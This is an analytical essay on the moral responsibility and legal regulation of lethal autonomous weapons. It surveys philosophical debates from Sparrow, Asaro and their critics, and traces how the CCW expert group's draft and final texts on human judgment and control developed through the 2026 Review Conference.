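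The design would also let an operator override the ethical governor after it has blocked an attack. Two people would have to authorise the override, and the system would report it to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin's group add that it may be wiser to leave this option out.

They tried the advisor on two scenarios, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One scenario came from a video in which a helicopter pilot receives an order to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both. They had not yet found out whether people who use the advisor obey the laws of war more often.

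Such a record would make it much harder for an officer to claim not to have known what the weapon was allowed to attack. But the operator signs only for the rules, and the fault may lie in the software that decides who counts as surrendering. Arkin's group also excludes learning robots from its discussion. It argues that responsibility lies with the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot because they controlled its beliefs, which others can inspect.

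In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) think Arkin misses Sparrow's point because he closes the gap by making the robot less autonomous. This is a fair objection to Arkin's argument as a reply to Sparrow, though an army might be content to avoid the problem without solving it.

Champagne and Tonkens still assume a fully autonomous robot and accept steps 2 and 4, but they reject the assumption that only someone who controlled or caused an act can be responsible for it. They propose that a president or general could sign a "blank check", publicly agreeing to take the blame or praise for whatever the robots do. They compare this to a ship's captain, who answers for the crew as part of the job. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame an officer for a robot's crimes, but Champagne and Tonkens think free and informed consent makes it fair. They argue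 that nobody should deploy the robots unless someone is willing to sign.

The proposal would give leaders a strong reason to be careful, and it deals with much of the unfairness to the officer. It does less for the victims. If a mother volunteers to serve her son's sentence for murder, her consent may make the punishment less unfair to her, but she is still not the murderer. Unlike the mother, the general could have kept the robots at home, and so is responsible for the decision to use them, as the replies to step 3 had already established. The signature adds a promise to accept punishment, which Sparrow can say is not the same as guilt.

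### Does a machine have to suffer to deserve blame?

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* rejects step 4. It describes a hypothetical robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that an action was wrong and how serious it was, and makes the robot revise what it treats as permissible. The robot would feel no pain, but it could respond to criticism, acknowledge that it had done wrong and tell people how it was changing. The essay argues that such a robot could deserve blame if blame is for marking wrongs and getting wrongdoers to acknowledge them, and that destroying or disabling the robot could also express condemnation and teach other robots.

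People may well be willing to blame robots. In one experiment that the essay describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had found too few items to win. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, and none said the same of a vending machine. But researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, so the players' willingness to blame it is poor evidence that it deserved blame.

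Whether step 4 holds depends on what punishment is for. If it is meant to prevent the next crime, retraining the aircraft may do that better than prison does for people. If wrongdoers ought to suffer for what they did, punishing a robot that feels no pain is no use. Sparrow assumes that punishment requires suffering, and he imagines telling a grieving relative that the machine is "suffering" because nobody has oiled its gears. The essay suggests that the desire to see someone hurt may be a stronger objection to human punishment than to robots. That point has some merit, but an army could rely on this answer only after building the kind of robot the essay describes, which does not exist yet.

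In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) argues that Sparrow's account of the machine is incoherent. He thinks that if the weapon makes genuine decisions, it is responsible for them and probably has rights or interests too, and that otherwise the people who designed and used it are responsible. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) repeats the argument and adds that no computer program will ever be a genuine agent. He also worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages engineers and officers to think that a wrongful death has nothing to do with them.

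Sparrow's best answer is the example of child soldiers, who seem to make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. Robillard could reply that responsibility comes in degrees. In a 2017 blog post, Robillard says that a weapon with some autonomy would bear responsibility in proportion to that autonomy. But then part of the blame for the massacre would belong to the weapon, which nobody could punish.

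The other side of Robillard's choice also has a difficulty. He accepts that accidents happen in which nobody could have foreseen the harm and nobody is responsible. Sparrow agrees, but step 1 concerns what *typically* happens. If most of the wrongful deaths a weapon caused were blameless accidents, Robillard would see no new moral problem, while Sparrow would see a reason not to use the weapon.

### Killings that are nobody's fault

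Simpson and Müller accept that some robot killings could be nobody's fault, and they reject step 1. Their argument starts with a bridge, which engineers build to a required standard of reliability that Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. The engineers are to blame if the bridge collapses because they used too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is if it collapses under rain expected once in 300 years, because making it stronger would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

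Governments would have to set the tolerance level for autonomous weapons, engineers to meet it, and commanders to use the weapons within the specified limits. Anyone who failed could be to blame for the resulting deaths. A few people might still be wrongly killed even if everyone did their job. Simpson and Müller think that is permissible if the risk is fair.

Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which means 40 expected deaths.

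| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Simpson and Müller think Policy F is wrong because, although it saves more lives than E, it makes a million people five times less safe than they were. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. They argue that autonomous weapons could be like G because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less than they do from human soldiers. They require that the weapons endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

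As stated, these conditions protect civilians, but the victims in Sparrow's example are soldiers. A weapon could meet both conditions and still bomb every column that tried to surrender. Extending the conditions to everyone who is immune from attack would easily fix this, and Simpson and Müller leave room for different views about who that is.

The Gradient's essay raises a more serious objection. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it endangers civilians less than any before it, and then one of its soldiers commits a war crime. The battalion's good record would not settle whether the soldier is to blame. If the aircraft in Sparrow's case really decided to kill, its decision is more like the soldier's crime than like a bridge collapse. Simpson and Müller say that the malfunctions for which nobody is to blame occur at a lower level of autonomy, probably in machines that cannot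 choose their own ends. Their account is therefore most convincing for weapons to which Sparrow's argument does not apply.

Sparrow made an argument against Arkin in 2016 that can serve as another reply to Simpson and Müller. He argued that an army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. He also doubted that civilians' preferences would help the army's case. People may prefer a robot to a frightened, badly trained soldier, but they did not ask to be threatened by either. Simpson and Müller can answer that an army is not negligent if it has reduced the risk as far as possible. But there is still disagreement about whether such an army may impose the remaining risk on people who never agreed to it.

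### From responsibility to respect

By 2016 Sparrow had moved from the responsibility gap to an objection based on respect, which keeps the idea behind step 1. He considered what follows if the weapon is an agent and if it is a tool.

If an autonomous weapon is an agent of some limited kind, it may come between the commander and the victim, and the attack then lacks the respect that Sparrow requires. If it is only a tool, the commander is the killer and there is no responsibility gap, but Sparrow then asks whether it is an acceptable tool to kill with. Defenders of autonomous weapons often say that a missile does the same thing to its victim whether a pilot or a computer fires it. Sparrow replies that if they count the whole robot as the commander's weapon when assigning responsibility, they must also consider the whole robot, not just the missile, when judging whether the weapon is acceptable.

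This version applies to much simpler machines than the aircraft that bombs prisoners, and Sparrow thinks it can justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons. But it depends on public revulsion, which Simpson and Müller expect to fade as robots become ordinary, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Sparrow concedes that people got used to submarines and artillery, but he suspects robots will be different because people who live among them will want to keep a clear line between "us" and "them".

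## Must a human judge each use of lethal force, and what have states agreed?

Sparrow's later objection weakens if the public stops minding robots that kill. Peter Asaro seeks a more secure basis in existing law. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity already require human judgment, although no treaty states this directly. If he is right, a ban would only make explicit a requirement that states have accepted for decades.

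### The argument from the laws of war

Asaro first argues that the rules are hard to apply. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's guidance sets three tests for this. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause the harm directly, in one step. And it must be designed to help one side in the conflict against another. If a patrol sees two men shooting at each other beside a car, the shooting passes the first two tests, but it fails the third if the men are only fighting over who owns the car. A camera can detect the guns much more easily than the reason for the fight. Asaro thinks these tests require understanding people's intentions and their society, and he points out that the ICRC calls them guidelines, not rules.

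Better software might resolve that point, but Asaro's other arguments do not depend on how well the machine performs. He argues that soldiers have a legal duty to deliberate, which no calculation can fulfil. An officer who weighs civilian deaths against the capture of a bridge has no fixed scale for comparing them, because judgments like the officer's partly determine what the bridge is worth. Asaro also argues that only people can hold the authority to kill. A general can delegate it to a colonel, and so on down to a private, but each remains answerable and has to supervise the next. A machine cannot be answerable, so nobody can delegate the authority to it. Finally, he compares killing in war with a trial. Due process includes a right to challenge a rule, or how an official applied it, before someone who can understand the challenge. Asaro would reject an automated judge even if it made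 fewer mistakes than human judges, and he rejects automated killing for the same reason.

Asaro concludes that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has decided, "in each and every case", that the force is legitimate. The human must have enough time, training and information, and must be accountable. A badly trained person who presses a button to approve a stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton". The treaty Asaro proposes would therefore regulate how people decide to attack, whereas earlier arms treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects.

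The comparison with a trial is the weakest part of this argument. Enemy soldiers get no hearing, and the law generally permits killing them because they are enemy soldiers, even when they are asleep. The point about deliberation shows that the 1949 Geneva Conventions were written with human soldiers in mind. Traffic laws also assumed a human driver for most of their history, but that does not mean they banned driverless cars. The point about delegation is stronger, but it does not show how often a human has to decide.

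The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban, had complained that people simply accept or reject the principle that a human must decide. Asaro replies that the principle is implicit in the law. But if the law merely assumed that soldiers would be human, defenders of autonomous weapons can ask why it should continue to require humans, and Asaro then has to rely on a moral argument.

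### Judgment that nobody can write down

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue first, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), that moral judgment cannot be codified. No list of rules, however long, captures what a good person sees in a new situation, so a robot that follows rules cannot reproduce that person's judgment. This directly challenges Arkin's ethical governor, which works by checking coded rules.

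This argument is weaker against software that learns from examples. Engineers could train a system on thousands of decisions by experienced military lawyers without anyone writing down the principle behind them. Purves and his co-authors would say that the system still lacks moral imagination and experience. But people could test whether it actually goes wrong in cases unlike those it learned from.

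Their second claim holds even if the machine always makes the right choice. A racist who longs to kill members of some ethnic group might join a just war because it lets him do so legally, and then obey every rule. Most people would still think something was wrong with the way he fights, because he kills for terrible reasons. An autonomous weapon feels no hatred, but it also has no good reasons for killing, much like a soldier who happens to follow orders but does not care about right and wrong. Purves and his co-authors conclude that its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, even if they were otherwise as good as a human's or better.

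That is a modest conclusion. Many soldiers fight for pay or because the state conscripted them, and few people would accept more civilian deaths in order to have soldiers with better motives. Treating the weapon as the one whose reasons count is also a problem. Nobody objects to bullets for lacking reasons, because the reasons that matter belong to the person who fires. If an autonomous weapon is just a complicated tool, the reasons that matter are those of the officer who launches it.

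### Is one decision at launch enough?

The example of that officer is also the best reply to Asaro. Additional Protocol I addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who may be far from the target. An artillery officer does not consider each person under the shells. If the officer's judgment is enough to make a barrage lawful, a careful officer's decision to launch an autonomous weapon might satisfy the law too.

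Asaro requires a human decision about each use of force, so his requirement depends on what counts as one use. If an officer sends a munition over a desert for 20 minutes to destroy a single radar, it is natural to say that the officer decided on one attack. This is less clear if the officer sends 50 munitions over a province for a week. By Thursday, a family may have parked next to a launcher that stood alone on Monday, and the officer's decision on Monday did not take them into account.

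So judgment at launch can be enough, but only if the mission is small enough that the officer's understanding of it stays roughly accurate. Asaro would probably want more, but he has to explain why the 20-minute mission is worse than the barrage, in which nobody considers the individual victims either. He acknowledges that mines, some guided missiles and some automatic defences are precursors of autonomous weapons, and he leaves negotiators to decide whether to exempt borderline cases such as missile defence.

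### Would a ban cost lives?

Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks, four of which would hit civilians. A human who can only approve or reject its proposals cannot add a fifth attack that would hit civilians, and even a tired reviewer might stop one of the four. This supports Asaro's suggestion that an accurate machine should advise people without replacing them. It also means that human review does not by itself make targeting worse.

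Requiring human review could harm civilians when the reviewer is too slow or out of radio contact, or when an army that cannot use an autonomous weapon fires artillery instead. Someone who thinks the law's main purpose is to protect civilians will find the duty Asaro defends very hard to accept in those cases. The problem is mostly hypothetical for now, because there is little public evidence that autonomous weapons spare civilians.

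### Dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons base their moral objection on dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine that decides to kill treats its victim as an object, because it cannot understand the value of a human life.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who is herself critical of these weapons, advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). People mean several different things by dignity, and on some of those meanings it is unclear why an autonomous weapon violates it more than other weapons do. A soldier who burns to death in a tank does not die with more dignity because a human aimed the missile. Sharkey thinks campaigners can also point to the risk that autonomous weapons will break the laws of war and make the world less stable.

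She is right that the word adds little to the simpler complaint that nobody considered whether this person should die.

### What diplomats drafted

States began informal talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014 and set up the Group of Governmental Experts soon afterwards. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that by 2023 the group had agreed that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of these weapons' operations. Later that year the CCW's members told the group to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant they wanted the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be a treaty.

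By 18 December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) had produced a provisional draft, in which it wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Under the draft, states should maintain this control by limiting the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, as well as the duration, area and number of those attacks. A human should assess the legal obligations. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even by learning during the operation, and either people should be able to switch it off in time or it should be able to disable itself.

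Under these terms, an officer could send a munition to look for radars in a ten-kilometre square for 40 minutes and allow it three attacks. The officer would judge the mission at launch, and the limits would keep that judgment from going out of date, but nobody would judge each radar individually before the munition attacked it. Asaro wanted a deliberate decision about each target, which the draft did not require.

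The limits are sensible, but the wording is loose. Under the draft, states "should" apply them, and an army can always argue that very little control is appropriate in its context. A ship under missile attack may have a good case for that, while an army in a crowded town would not. However, the draft let the army make the first assessment.

The drafters also wrote that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", a position consistent with both Sparrow's and Asaro's arguments. States and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about the weapons, and states must investigate incidents that may have broken the law. This rules out blaming the computer but does not solve Sparrow's problem, because the officer in his example decided only to launch the aircraft, not to massacre prisoners.

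### What changed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September 2026, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock and the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised draft from the day before adoption. A week after adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

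Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. France was much happier with the report but listed subjects still missing from it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" needed | "Control and human judgment" still required |
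| Law covered | International law, particularly IHL | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | Prohibitions must be taken into account | References removed |
| Weapon changes its own mission | Not significantly without a human | Missing, according to France |
| Later modifications to a weapon | Legal review if they matter significantly | Missing, according to France |

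By September 2026, negotiators had also taken out a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In January, observers noted that the draft did not cover predictability, traceability or reliability (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). By July, the draft included the requirement, which the ICRC (2026) praised for helping to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

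This deletion matters if judgment at launch is supposed to be enough, because an officer cannot sensibly judge a mission without knowing how the weapon is likely to behave. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the final text does require people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and that it specifies how they exercise control. Panama regretted that some practical guidance on human judgment was missing. Their descriptions do not show how many of December's limits on targets, time, area and attacks remain in the final text.

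Losing the wider reference to international law particularly affects Asaro's case, because he relied on human rights law as well as the laws of war and wanted the same duty to bind police and border guards.

### Where states stand

Russia told delegates in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that these weapons could significantly reduce harm. That is close to Arkin's view, but Arkin proposed specific software to restrain the weapons. Russia accepts that humans should keep control, but wants each state to decide how. Ukrainian investigators say Russia sent an autonomous drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

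The United States praised the agreed text on control and human judgment. It wanted further work on how existing law applies and voluntary exchanges between states about their own practice. Anderson and Waxman took a similar approach, wanting norms for the weapons but no prohibition. Turkey rejected nearly every point of Asaro's position. A United Nations transcript records its view that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control over a weapon.

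The United Kingdom welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty. France favoured prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. It was willing to negotiate an instrument but would accept less if others could not agree. Germany had backed the same approach in a 2022 joint paper with France and other European states. Both countries also joined in a joint paper for the Review Conference. Peru has long supported a ban, but in September its ambassador was chairing the committee on these weapons and promised to run it impartially.

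The ICRC (2026) asks for more than any of these governments did. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricts the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, but was willing to leave this to later negotiations. Such a ban would address much of Asaro's concern without requiring a human to approve every shot at a radar. It would not address all of it, because people inside the tanks would still die.

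The philosophers and the diplomats had some direct contact. Asaro and Sparrow were two of the four founders, in 2009, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for talks on a prohibition. Arkin debated another founder, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, at the CCW's first expert meeting on the subject in May 2014. Diplomats therefore had a chance to hear the arguments, but this is weak evidence that they took their wording from those arguments, because military lawyers and the ICRC had also been discussing human judgment.

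### The Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128). Midway through the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that even more states supported a binding agreement. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member could block negotiations.

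In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The talks ran past their Friday deadline as negotiators considered a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

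States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding, and attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

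Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of governments did this for landmines in 1997, negotiating a separate ban after the CCW had produced only weak rules the year before. Asaro cites that treaty as evidence that a ban can make a weapon harder to sell and use even without eliminating it. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving. South Africa, which wants a negotiated agreement on autonomous weapons, warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, because it brings together states with very different military capabilities.
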